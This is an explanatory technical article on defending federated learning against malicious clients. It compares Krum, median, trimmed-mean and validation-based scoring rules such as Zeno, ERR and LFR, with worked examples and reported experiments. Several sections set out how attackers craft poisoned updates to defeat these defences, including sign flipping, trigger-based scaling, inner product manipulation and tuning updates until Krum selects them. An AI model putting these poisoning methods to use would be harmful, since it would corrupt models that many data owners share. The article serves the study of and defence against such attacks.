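# Scoring federated client updates by their effect on loss or accuracy

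## What does the server see, and what can clean data tell it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. A central server runs the training, and the owners' machines, called clients, do most of the computing. Each client uses its own data to compute an update, which is either a gradient or a change to the model's parameters, and the server combines these updates into the next version of the model. The server never receives the raw data, so they stay private, but it also cannot check how a client produced its update, and one client that sends a harmful update can spoil the model for everyone. One family of defences gives the server its own small, clean, labelled dataset, called the validation data, and uses it to measure how each update affects the model before the update takes effect.

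### One round of training

A model is a function with a list of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written x. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of examples, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Accuracy is the share of examples the model labels correctly. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate, γ, sets how far they move in one step. Each client estimates the gradient from a batch, a small random sample of examples, so two honest clients send slightly different gradients even when their data come from the same source.

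The simplest arrangement is distributed gradient descent with a parameter server, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe as a loop of synchronous rounds. The server broadcasts the current parameters to m clients. Each client draws a batch and computes a gradient g. The clients upload their gradients, and the server averages them and takes one step:

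x_new = x − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m) / m

Federated learning keeps this loop but makes each client do more work per round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. A phone uploads slowly (they assume 1 MB per second or less) but computes quickly relative to the little data it holds. So in each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients, and each chosen client takes many gradient steps on its own data before uploading the result. The server then averages the results, weighting each client by its number of examples. This method, FedAvg, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the version with a single gradient per round. A client can send its new model or only the change, with little difference between the two. For the combining rules that Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019)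 study in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, sending models is equivalent to sending gradients.

The server receives each client's update as a list of numbers. One of the digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters, so each update to it is a list of that length. Nothing in the list shows which examples produced it, or whether any did. McMahan and colleagues also point out that averaging does not require knowing the source of an update, so clients can send theirs through an anonymising network. This helps privacy, but the server may then not know who sent an update, which gives it one less way to check it.

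### One bad update in ten

Suppose a model has one parameter x, a loss of x², and a current value of x = 1. The gradient there is 2. With ten honest clients and γ = 0.1, the average gradient is 2, the parameter moves to 0.8, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64.

Now suppose one of the ten clients sends −10 times the gradient, which is −20. The other nine follow the procedure and contribute 18, so the total is −2 and the average is −0.2. The parameter moves to 1.02 and the loss rises to about 1.04. If this happens every round, x grows by 2% a round instead of shrinking by 20%, and after a hundred rounds the loss is above 50.

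An attacker who knows the other clients' updates can choose the exact average, not just reverse its direction. If the other nine updates add up to 18 and the malicious client wants the average to be −2, it sends −38. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if the server combines updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single client can make the combination equal any vector, so weighting clients by the size of their datasets does not help.

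### What a malicious client may do

Researchers call such clients "Byzantine", after a classic fault model in distributed computing. The term covers attackers as well as clients that misbehave because of hardware or software failures or corrupted local data, according to *ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software framework for testing defences. The formal model allows q of the m updates in each round to hold arbitrary values, whatever the cause.

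The rest of the threat model is deliberately pessimistic. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that malicious clients may know everything about the system and the learning algorithm, and that they may collude. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) adds that the set of malicious clients can change from round to round, so the server cannot identify them once and ban them. Only the server is beyond the attacker's reach. An attacker can also register fake clients, so it doesn't need to break into anyone's phone.

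Proofs have to cover every attack that this model permits. Experiments use a handful of simple ones:

- In label flipping, the client follows the procedure on mislabelled data. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the usual recipe replaces each label by nine minus itself, so a picture of a 2 carries the label 7.
- In sign flipping, the client computes the correct gradient and sends its negative, sometimes enlarged. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, use the factor −10 of the example above.
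- In scaling, the client multiplies its update by a large number so that it dominates the average. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, test a version in which the client first trains on examples that contain a hidden trigger, then multiplies the update by the number of clients to undo the dilution from averaging.

Some studies also test random noise as an attack. The size of the malicious updates strongly affects the results. In the Zeno experiments, 8 of 20 clients flipped the sign of their updates without enlarging them, and plain averaging still trained well. The eight flipped updates cancel eight of the twelve honest ones, so the average is about a fifth of the true update and still points in a direction that lowers the loss. With 12 of 20 clients flipping, the average points in a direction that raises it. Withstanding only unscaled flips by a minority of clients is therefore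 very weak evidence that a defence works, because plain averaging withstands them too.

### Comparing updates with one another

Early defences replaced the average with a rule less sensitive to extreme values. Yin and colleagues analyse two such rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. In the example with nine updates of 2 and one of −20, both rules return 2.

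Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, picks one client's whole update. If there are m clients and the server expects q of them to be malicious, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the m − q − 2 updates closest to it, then picks the update with the lowest score. It counts only the closest updates because two colluding clients can defeat a rule that sums the squared distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest clients send 2 and one malicious client sends −98. A second malicious client can then send about −9.1, which is the average of all ten updates. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the server would pick −9.1 and take a step that increases the loss. Under Krum, the honest updates score zero and the −9.1 scores about 740, so the server picks a 2.

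All three rules need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones. If six of the ten clients send −20 and the other four send 2, the median is −20. The trimmed mean is negative for any amount of trimming, going from −11.75 if the server drops one value from each end to −20 if it drops four. Either rule then moves the model in the direction that increases the loss. Krum also fails, because the six identical updates are at distance zero from one another, while honest updates always differ a little through sampling. Krum's guarantee requires 2q + 2 < m, which allows at most 8 malicious clients in 20.

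A better comparison would not remove this limit, as Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) explain in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. If half of the data are real and half are fake, and the two halves have the same distribution except for a large shift, nothing in the dataset can be used to tell which half is which. A learner can at best return a short list of answers, one of which is right. Whether honest clients are the majority depends on the deployment, and they may not be. *FedGuard* (2025) cites an estimate that attackers may already have compromised more than 90% of registered accounts on certain mobile systems.

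Krum, the trimmed mean and the median can fail when an attacker controls well under half of the clients. Cao and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the system and control of 20 clients in 100, on a handwritten-digit task where clients held moderately different data. An attack designed against Krum raised the error rate of the Krum-trained model from 0.10 to 0.91. An attack designed against the other two rules raised the error rate from 0.06 to 0.23 with the trimmed mean and from 0.06 to 0.43 with the median. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) report that median and trimmed-mean rules often lose effectiveness when client data are non-identical, since an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

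Another problem with Krum, which Xie and colleagues point out, is that its proof requires the true gradient to be large compared with the noise in honest updates. The gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum of the loss, so the condition becomes less likely to hold as the model improves.

### An outside test

With clean data, the server no longer has to rely on the clients to work out which clients to trust. In the earlier example with x = 1, suppose the server can estimate the loss from a few validation samples. Applying the update 2 moves the parameter to 0.8 and lowers the loss by 0.36. Applying −20 moves it to 3 and raises the loss by 8. Each update is tested separately, so these results would be the same even if nine of the ten clients had sent −20. The descent score is based on this test and also subtracts a penalty for the update's size.

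An honest majority of clients is then no longer required. Zeno's convergence proof assumes only one honest client among the m. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) likewise needs only the server and one honest client, and it does not require the number of malicious clients in advance.

Theory suggests that choosing among candidate answers takes far less data than learning one. Charikar and colleagues estimate informally that the number of verified points needed to find a good answer in a list grows only as the logarithm of the list's length. The chosen answer cannot be better than the best candidate, though. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier algorithms in this line of work produced only inaccurate lists, so the answer selected using the verified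 points was inaccurate too.

In two sets of experiments, the server's clean data was not enough to train a good model without the clients. Cao and colleagues found that a model the server trained alone on 100 clean digits had an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.05 when the server used the same 100 examples to vet the clients' updates. In the Zeno++ experiments, the server held 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and training on those alone also gave poor results.

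A hundred examples are few enough to label by hand. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had employees type on its Gboard phone keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction. Xie and colleagues suggest getting the data from a trusted third party, or from a group of trusted clients who upload some of their data with noise added for privacy. The server can also use clean data to compute a reference direction for updates. In FLTrust, it does this by training briefly on its clean examples, then gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also takes its reference direction from a small trusted dataset.

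### The sample has to stand in for the real objective

Training aims to minimise F(x), the average loss over all the data the model is for. The server cannot compute F, so it computes f_r(x), the average loss on a scoring batch of n_r validation samples drawn for the round. The Zeno analysis assumes that E[f_r(x)] = F(x), meaning that the scoring batch gives the right loss on average, though any one batch may be off. Zeno++ lets the validation data differ from the training data, but assumes that the expected squared distance between the gradient on a scoring batch and the true gradient never exceeds a constant, which also appears in the bound on the final error.

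The estimate can be wrong because of noise or bias, and more samples reduce only the noise. Suppose a digit recogniser's validation data contain almost no sevens. An honest client whose data are mostly sevens sends an update that improves accuracy on sevens but slightly reduces it on other digits. The update looks harmful on the server's data, so the server wrongly rejects it. A larger scoring batch from the same source would only make this mistake more likely.

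This assumption is in tension with the reason for using federated learning. McMahan and colleagues recommend it for tasks where real user data are clearly better than any substitute a company could gather centrally, and they note that the language of chat messages differs considerably from standard text collections such as Wikipedia. The server therefore needs a sample that resembles data it was never supposed to have. Experiments have to determine how close the resemblance must be. Cao and colleagues deliberately over-represented one class in their clean dataset and found that FLTrust still worked as long as the mismatch was not too large. However, FLTrust compares update directions, so the result applies to loss-based scoring only by analogy.

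An operator who accepts the assumption still has three settings to choose. The first is the number of validation samples in the scoring batch. A small batch may rank updates wrongly, but a larger one adds to the server's work. The second is the acceptance threshold, the fixed score that an update must reach. A strict threshold rejects some honest updates, while a lax one accepts harmful ones. The third is b, the number of updates the server discards when it ranks a whole round and drops the worst. If b is smaller than the number of malicious clients, some of their updates will enter the average. If b is much larger, the server averages fewer honest updates and takes a noisier step.

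## How does Zeno score and select client updates?

Zeno uses two of these settings, the scoring batch size and b, and has no acceptance threshold. Xie and colleagues designed it for distributed gradient descent, where each update is a gradient, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. In every round the server scores each update separately, ranks them all and averages the best.

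### The score and the round

For an update u and current parameters x, the descent score is:

Score(u, x) = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

The first term is the average loss on the scoring batch before the server changes the model. The second is the loss on the same batch after a trial step that uses u alone. Their difference estimates how much the update lowers the loss, and is negative if the update raises it. In the last term, ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the update, and ρ, the size penalty, is a small positive constant. The server needs only loss values for this, not a gradient of its own.

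Zeno changes only what the server does with the updates once it has them. In each round, after all m updates have arrived, the server takes four steps:

1. It draws n_r validation samples.
2. It computes the loss at x and at the m trial points, which gives m scores.
3. It sorts the updates by score, discards the b lowest and takes a plain average of the other m − b.
4. It moves the parameters by −γ times that average.

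Scoring requires modest computation. With 20 clients and four validation samples, the server evaluates the loss on single examples 21 × 4 = 84 times. Krum needs 190 pairwise distances between updates for the same 20 clients, and Xie and colleagues assume that one distance and one loss evaluation take roughly the same computation, since both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. By the same estimate, Zeno takes four times as much computation as the median. A client that computes a gradient on 100 examples still does more work than the server. In a later comparison on heart recordings, *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) found that rounds took about a fifth longer with Zeno than with undefended training.

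Xie and colleagues chose ranking over a fixed cutoff because they expected the scores to produce false rejections. A score from a handful of samples is noisy, so with a fixed cutoff an unlucky batch could eliminate nearly every honest client. Ranking always leaves m − b updates. However, the server averages the top m − b updates even if every one of them raises the loss, and it discards the other b even if all of them help.

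### An example with five updates

In this example, a model has two parameters and the loss F(x) = ½‖x‖². The current parameters are (2, 0), so the loss is 2 and the true gradient is also (2, 0). The example uses γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, and assumes for now that the scoring batch gives the true loss. Three honest clients send noisy versions of the gradient. One of the two malicious clients sends a large update in the wrong direction, and the other sends almost nothing.

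| Update | Client | Loss after a trial step | Fall in loss | Penalty ρ‖u‖² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0.3) | honest | 1.585 | 0.415 | 0.002 | 0.413 |
| (1.8, −0.4) | honest | 1.657 | 0.343 | 0.002 | 0.341 |
| (1.5, 0.6) | honest | 1.713 | 0.287 | 0.001 | 0.286 |
| (0.05, 0) | malicious | 1.990 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| (−20, 0) | malicious | 8.000 | −6.000 | 0.200 | −6.200 |

With b = 2, the server keeps only the three honest updates. Their average is about (1.83, 0.17), and the step lowers the loss from 2 to 1.65. A plain average of all five would raise it to 2.62.

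With b = 1, the server also averages in the near-zero update. That update does no damage by itself, but it makes up a quarter of the average, so the step along the gradient shrinks by about 24% and the loss falls only to 1.73. If both malicious clients had sent (−20, 0), the server would have kept one of those updates and the loss would have risen to about 2.79.

Zeno therefore requires b to be at least q, the number of malicious clients. Adding malicious updates to a ranking of the honest ones can only raise the score at each rank, because a malicious update moves ahead of an honest one only by scoring higher. So for every k up to m − q, the kth-best update overall scores at least as well as the kth-best honest update. If b ≥ q, the server keeps at most m − q updates, so every update it keeps, even a malicious one, scores at least as well on that batch as some honest update. The convergence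 theorem builds on this comparison. With b = 1 in the example, the fourth-ranked update has no honest counterpart, so nothing limits how bad it can be.

Federated learning usually weights clients by dataset size, and *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) restates Zeno in that form. The server ranks the updates as before, then weights the ones it keeps by each client's number of examples. A malicious client can now also lie about that number, because the server never sees the examples. In the b = 1 case, if the client with the near-zero update claims ten times as much data as each honest client, the step along the gradient shrinks by 75% instead of 24%.

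### Why the server draws the batch last

In Zeno, the server draws its scoring samples only after all the updates have arrived, and it draws new ones every round. If it announced its four scoring images at the start of the round, a malicious client could build an update that fits those images very well but ruins the model on everything else, and that update would probably rank first. Malicious clients may know the true loss F, but they cannot know which samples the server will use to estimate it, so their updates are statistically independent of the scoring batch.

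The protection depends on the server having many samples to draw from. An attacker who obtains a copy of a 100-image validation dataset can make one update that fits all 100 images, so they don't need to guess which four the server will pick.

Once scoring starts, the parameters are also no longer independent of the batch, because the server uses the batch to choose which updates to keep. Molodtsov and colleagues point out that the proof of Zeno's convergence theorem overlooks this.

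### What the size penalty does

With the example's settings, the penalty barely changes the scores of honest updates. For a small step along the gradient, the loss falls by about γ‖u‖² and the penalty is ρ‖u‖², so the penalty offsets a fraction ρ/γ of the fall, or 0.5% here. But the penalty grows with the square of the update's length, so it becomes important for very long updates.

Long updates are risky because the scoring batch may miss the harm they do. Suppose the four samples in some round contain no information about the second parameter, so the server's loss estimate is just half the square of the first. A malicious client sends (2.2, 30). On this batch the trial step lowers the loss by 0.416, as much as the best honest update does, but it raises the true loss from 2 to about 6.1. The penalty is 0.0005 × 904.84, or about 0.45, which brings the score down to −0.04, below all three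 honest updates. A more moderate (2.2, 10) would still come second with a score of 0.36, but applying it would raise the true loss only to about 2.08. The server can therefore still accept updates whose harm the batch misses, but the penalty limits how long they can be. Xie and colleagues give a similar reason for the penalty, which is that a small change does less harm even when it is faulty, and honest updates cancel it more easily.

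The proof also needs the penalty because the server scores updates one at a time but applies their average, and an average of good updates is not always good. Take one parameter y with loss (y² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. At y = 0 the loss is 1. With γ = 0.1, the updates 10 and −10 each bring the loss to zero, but their average is zero, so applying it leaves the loss at 1. The loss after the average update can exceed the mean loss after the individual updates only where the loss curves downwards, and the gap is larger when the updates are longer. The theorem therefore sets ρ = βγ²/2, where β has to exceed the strongest downward curvature of the loss. In this example that curvature is 4, so ρ would have to be about 0.02. Each of the two updates would then receive a penalty of 2 and score −1, while a zero update would score 0.

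A large ρ can make the server discard useful updates. If ρ is 0.11 instead of 0.0005 in the five-update example, the near-zero update scores 0.010 and all three honest updates score below zero, with the most useful one lowest of the three. With b = 2, the server then discards that update along with (−20, 0), and the step along the gradient is 39% shorter than before. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, require a larger ρ in theory, but that a larger ρ makes the ranking less sensitive to the loss and so raises the risk of accepting harmful updates. In practice, they advise using a small ρ and assuming that the loss is locally convex. Most of their experiments use ρ = 0.0005 with γ = 0.1, which corresponds to β = 0.1, so the theorem would cover those runs only if the network's loss hardly curved downwards.

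The penalty also does not help against every attack. Reversing an update's sign leaves its length unchanged, so the flipped update gets the same penalty as the original, and the server has to detect it from the loss alone.

### The experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a small image classifier, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used 20 clients, each computing its gradient on a batch of 100 images, and scored updates on n_r = 4 images. They compared Zeno with the plain mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum, and used the plain mean without failures as the ideal. Failures affected either 8 or 12 of the 20 clients. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

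With no failures and b = 4, Zeno converged as fast as the mean, and Krum converged slightly slower. Zeno discarded four honest updates in every round, a fifth of the total, without visibly slowing convergence.

Under label flipping with 8 malicious clients, Zeno (b = 9) performed about as well as Krum. With 12, Zeno (b = 16) did much better than all three comparison rules, though it converged more slowly than training without failures. Some of the slowdown occurs because, with b = 16, the server averages only four updates per round and so discards at least four of the eight honest ones.

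A hardware fault in the bits that store the signs could cause sign-bit flipping. Xie and colleagues made the attack harsher by copying one of the flipped gradients over all the others, so that every malicious client sent the same update. With 12 malicious clients, Zeno was the only rule that avoided catastrophic divergence. With 8, it beat the median and Krum.

Copying hurts Krum when only 8 clients are malicious. Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its 10 nearest neighbours. A copied update has seven neighbours at distance zero, so only three honest updates contribute to its total. A rough calculation, assuming distances are close to their averages, shows that Krum will pick a copied update once the squared length of the true gradient falls below about 1.2 times the variance of the honest updates. If the flipped gradients were all different, their distances to one another would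 match the distances among honest updates, and Krum would pick an honest one. So Krum becomes vulnerable to copying late in training, when gradients are small, which fits Xie and colleagues' objection to its guarantee.

In the last set of experiments, each client drew its images from a different part of the training data, and the learning rate was 0.05. Honest updates differed more from one another, which made faulty ones harder to identify. Under label flipping, Zeno still made reasonable progress, while the other rules, Krum in particular, did much worse. But the server could draw its scoring samples from the entire training set. Xie and colleagues had in mind volunteer computing, where a coordinator owns all the data and distributes it to clients. In federated learning the server doesn't have the clients' data, so this result is best read as a test of non-identical client data with an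 ideal scoring batch.

Xie and colleagues also varied ρ from 0.00025 to 0.002 and b from 8 to 18, and concluded that Zeno is robust to both choices. The evidence for ρ is weak. With γ = 0.1, the penalty across that range is 0.25% to 2% of the fall in loss from a small step along the gradient, so the results were unlikely to change much. The test also used 8 label-flipping clients out of 20, a setting where the undefended mean trains well too, so it can't show much about which values of ρ are safe.

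### Why the plain mean survived

Xie and colleagues attribute the mean's good performance with 8 malicious clients to cancellation, since neither kind of flipping makes a gradient longer. They add that the mean fails when the faulty gradients are larger, citing their own earlier work. In one experiment from that work, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018, *Phocas*) replaced 6 of 20 gradients with random vectors whose entries had a standard deviation of 200, and plain averaging failed.

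If 8 of 20 clients send the true gradient multiplied by −k and the other 12 send it unchanged, the average is (12 − 8k)/20 of the true gradient. This is zero at k = 1.5, and any larger k moves the model in the wrong direction.

Enlarging the faulty updates would probably have made the test easier for Zeno. In the example with two parameters, a flipped update of normal length, (−2, 0), scores about −0.42, and the enlarged (−20, 0) scores −6.2, so a noisy scoring batch is far more likely to misjudge the first. Xie and colleagues left the lengths alone, which makes the mean look better and the failures relatively hard for Zeno to handle. Zeno's results with 12 malicious clients are more impressive as a result.

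### What the tests leave out

The malicious clients in these experiments flipped labels or signs in every round, whatever the server did, and none took the descent score into account when choosing its update. The server also had a well-chosen b in each case (9 for 8 malicious clients and 16 for 12), which in practice would require a good guess at how many clients are malicious.

Performance against fixed failures is weak evidence of performance against an attacker who knows the defence. A couple of months before the final version of the Zeno paper, the same three researchers broke both the median and Krum with purpose-built attacks in *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019). In these attacks, called inner product manipulation, malicious clients choose updates that make the combined update point against the true gradient. The Zeno experiments did not include an equivalent attack on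 the descent score.

Later tests of Zeno against a wider range of failures gave worse results. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients, 4 of them (40%) malicious. Training on the honest updates alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Zeno reached 91.66% under label flipping, even though it had not identified the malicious clients, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe this attack as rather weak. Zeno's accuracy was 22.4% under sign flipping, 77.27% when the malicious clients sent gradients that were 1,000 rounds old, and 33.42% when they colluded to shift the average by a small amount within the normal spread of honest gradients.

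The sign-flipping result conflicts with the one Xie and colleagues reported. The networks were different, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest that Zeno likely used too few samples to tell whether a gradient had been reversed, but they did not test this by enlarging the scoring batch.

Molodtsov and colleagues tested Zeno on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart recordings. They used five clients, each representing a hospital, and a scoring set of 100 recordings from a separate public collection. They measured the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is close to zero if the model gives nearly every patient the same answer. Zeno's G-mean was 0.921 without an attack, 0.014 when three of the five clients used label flipping, and 0.102 when four used inner product manipulation. Undefended training did slightly better under both attacks, at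 0.262 and 0.197, but the detector was useless in all four cases.

Molodtsov and colleagues attribute Zeno's failures to its reliance on knowing the number of malicious clients. Their own method, BANT, also measures how much each update lowers the loss on the server's 100 recordings, but it bases each update's weight on that fall, carries over part of the weight from earlier rounds and ignores any update that raises the loss. It scored 0.956 and 0.946 under the same two attacks. The 100 recordings therefore held enough information to separate good updates from bad ones, at least for a method that doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. The comparison is imperfect because Molodtsov and colleagues ran BANT with the Adam optimiser's scaling of each parameter's step, and both they and Allen-Zhu and colleagues were testing Zeno against their own methods.

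## How do error-rate and loss-based rejection differ from Zeno?

Zeno scores each update by itself. Fang and colleagues proposed two rules that instead measure how much each client's update worsens the combined model. They presented the rules at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2020 as a first attempt at stopping the attacks on Krum, the trimmed mean and the median that they described in the same paper.

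### Scoring a client by leaving it out

Error-rate based rejection (ERR) and loss-function based rejection (LFR) both need a small validation dataset and a combining rule, such as Krum or the trimmed mean. In each round the server takes four steps:

1. It combines all m updates with the rule, which gives model A.
2. For each client, it combines the other m − 1 updates with the same rule, which gives model B.
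3. It tests A and B on the validation data. The client's leave-one-out impact is the error rate of A minus the error rate of B under ERR, or the loss of A minus the loss of B under LFR.
4. It discards the b clients with the largest impacts and combines the rest with the rule.

A positive impact means the model is worse with the client's update than without it. Fang and colleagues assume the server knows an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, and they set b to that bound. They also test a combination called Union, which discards every update that either rule discards, so it removes between b and 2b updates.

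In the earlier example with x = 1 and the loss x², nine honest clients send 2 and a malicious client sends −20. Averaging all ten updates gives a loss of 1.04. Without the malicious client the loss would be 0.64, so its impact is +0.40. Without one of the honest clients the loss would be 1.09, so each honest client has an impact of −0.05. With b = 1, the server discards the malicious update.

Zeno's scores for the same updates are much further apart, at about −8 and 0.36 before the size penalty, because the server tests each update alone and at full weight. When the server tests the combination instead, each update counts as only one part in m. With 100 clients, leaving one out moves an average by roughly a hundredth of an update, so the server has to detect a much smaller difference on the validation data. It also has to build and test 101 combined models in every round.

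### From training examples to clients

Both rules adapt older defences that filter training examples. Barreno and colleagues proposed Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how each training example affects the learned model's error rate and removes the examples that raise it most. A later variant, tRONI, measures only the effect on the one classification that an attacker wants to change. Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, which searches for the fixed-size subset of the training data and the model parameters that together give the lowest loss, and treats the remaining examples as malicious.

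A federated server can't use either method directly, because it never sees the training examples. A malicious client may not have used any bad examples at all, since it can make up its update. Fang and colleagues therefore evaluate clients instead of examples, and recombine the updates instead of retraining the model.

"Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning" describes ERR as the descendant of RONI and LFR as the descendant of TRIM. Like TRIM, LFR measures loss and removes a fixed number of suspected attackers. But it scores clients one at a time, as RONI scores examples, while TRIM evaluates a whole subset at once. LFR is therefore closer to RONI with a finer measure. A joint search could remove a group of colluding clients even when removing any one of them has no effect. But the server could not try every subset, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to discard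 20 clients out of 100.

### What each test can miss

Testing an update alone can miss harm that appears only when updates are combined, as with the earlier pair of updates, 10 and −10, which each help alone but cancel out when averaged. A leave-one-out test detects this harm because the loss is 1 with both clients and 0 when either one is removed, so each has an impact of +1. With b = 1, the server can discard either of them.

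Unlike Zeno, ERR and LFR have no size penalty. They rely on the combining rule, either the trimmed mean or the median, to limit the damage from very long updates. They apply this rule a second time in step 4, after the rejections, so they have a second check on malicious updates that pass the scoring, which Zeno does not.

The combining rule can also prevent the test from detecting malicious clients. In the earlier case where six of ten clients send −20 and four send 2, the median stays at −20 whichever client the server leaves out, so all ten impacts are zero and can't be used to rank the clients. Zeno would put the four honest updates first, because each lowers the loss when the server tries it alone. ERR and LFR therefore need an honest majority when their combining rule does, and Fang and colleagues assume throughout that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

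With a plain average, LFR would find the six malicious clients in this example, whose impacts are +0.40 each against −0.64 for the honest ones. But plain averaging lets two colluding clients protect each other. Suppose eight honest clients send 2 and two malicious ones send 300 and −338. The large values nearly cancel, and the combined update of −2.2 raises the loss from 1 to 1.49. Leaving out the client that sent 300 would raise the loss to 21, and leaving out the other would raise it to 6.3. Both malicious clients therefore seem more valuable than the honest ones, with impacts of about −19.5 and −4.8 against −0.12 for each honest client. With b = 2 the server discards two honest clients, and the loss after the step is 1.76, higher than the 1.49 it would get by discarding nobody. Zeno would rank both malicious updates last. A trimmed mean would also remove them, because they are the largest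 and smallest values.

### The attacks

Fang and colleagues designed their attacks to do lasting damage without sending conspicuous updates. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall if all clients were honest, then chooses malicious updates that move the combined model as far as possible the other way. The errors accumulate over hundreds of rounds.

Against Krum, the attacker starts from the model that the server sent out and moves every parameter a distance λ in the wrong direction. It starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum would select the resulting model. One malicious client sends this model, and the others send models within a distance of 0.01 of it, so that it has close neighbours. Fang and colleagues avoided exact copies because the server could easily spot them. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the malicious clients send values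 just above the highest or just below the lowest honest value for each parameter, whichever does harm.

In the full-knowledge version, the attacker sees every client's update. In the partial-knowledge version, it sees only the updates its own clients would have sent if they were honest, and uses them to estimate the rest. The estimates are fairly good. With a neural network, 100 clients and the trimmed mean, the attacker guessed the right direction for 76% of the parameters.

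Simple attacks did far less damage. Label flipping left the error of a Krum-trained digit classifier at 0.13, while the partial-knowledge attack raised it from 0.14 to 0.72 and the full-knowledge attack raised it to 0.80.

### The results

Fang and colleagues tested ERR, LFR and Union on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. There were 100 clients with moderately non-identical data, and 20 of them were malicious. The server scored clients on 100 examples and discarded 20 in each round, or up to 40 with Union. Training lasted 500 rounds, and each figure is an average over 50 runs. Each attack targeted either Krum or the trimmed mean, and Fang and colleagues ran it against all three combining rules:

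| Combining rule | Rule the attack targets | No rejection | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

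Without an attack, the error was 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median, whichever defence the server used. LFR therefore completely removed the effect of the trimmed-mean attack on both the trimmed mean and the median. When the Krum attack was used against Krum, the model got about half of the digits wrong under all three defences.

In 9 of the 18 combinations, the error was higher with the defence than with no rejection, although in two of them the rise was only 0.01. The largest increase was for the median with ERR, from 0.19 to 0.25. Fang and colleagues explain that the server may have discarded honest clients. In the runs without an attack, every rejected client was honest and the error did not change, so losing 20 honest updates did no visible harm by itself. The harm probably came from losing honest clients while malicious ones stayed. If all 20 rejected clients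 are honest, the malicious share rises from 20% to 25%, and with Union it can rise to 33%.

The test favoured the defences. The server knew exactly how many clients were malicious, and its 100 validation examples came from the MNIST test images, so they matched the data used to measure the error. The attacker had only partial knowledge and targeted the combining rule without accounting for the rejection step. The full-knowledge attack is much stronger against the trimmed mean, where it raised the error to 0.52 without rejection, but Fang and colleagues did not report how well ERR or LFR work against it. They tested the attacks on four datasets and on neural networks, but the defences only on this task.

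### Why loss worked better than error

On 100 examples, the error rate can change only in steps of 0.01. Removing one of 100 clients often changes the combined model too little to change any example's predicted label, so that client's impact under ERR is exactly zero. If most clients tie at zero, the server has almost no basis for choosing which 20 to discard. Fang and colleagues do not specify how the server breaks ties.

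LFR uses the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Suppose leaving a client out raises that probability from 0.60 to 0.61 on one image. The predicted label stays the same, so ERR records no change, but the loss on that image falls from 0.511 to 0.494. LFR adds up many small changes like this.

In the trimmed-mean attack, the rule drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values of each parameter. If the 20 malicious values all lie above the honest ones, the rule averages the 60 highest honest values, and the result is too high by about 0.4 standard deviations if the honest values follow a bell curve. When the server leaves out one malicious client, the rule drops the highest honest value instead, and the average falls by about 0.03 standard deviations. This change is tiny, but it moves most of the classifier's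 nearly 8,000 parameters in the right direction together, whereas leaving out an honest client moves some parameters one way and some the other.

In this idealised case, removing any one malicious client has the same effect, because the rule would have dropped all of their values anyway. LFR therefore gives the 20 malicious clients equal positive impacts and ranks them together at the top, which fits the fall in error from 0.23 to 0.12. Under ERR, a shift of that size may not change the predicted label of any of the 100 examples, which fits the much smaller improvement to 0.21.

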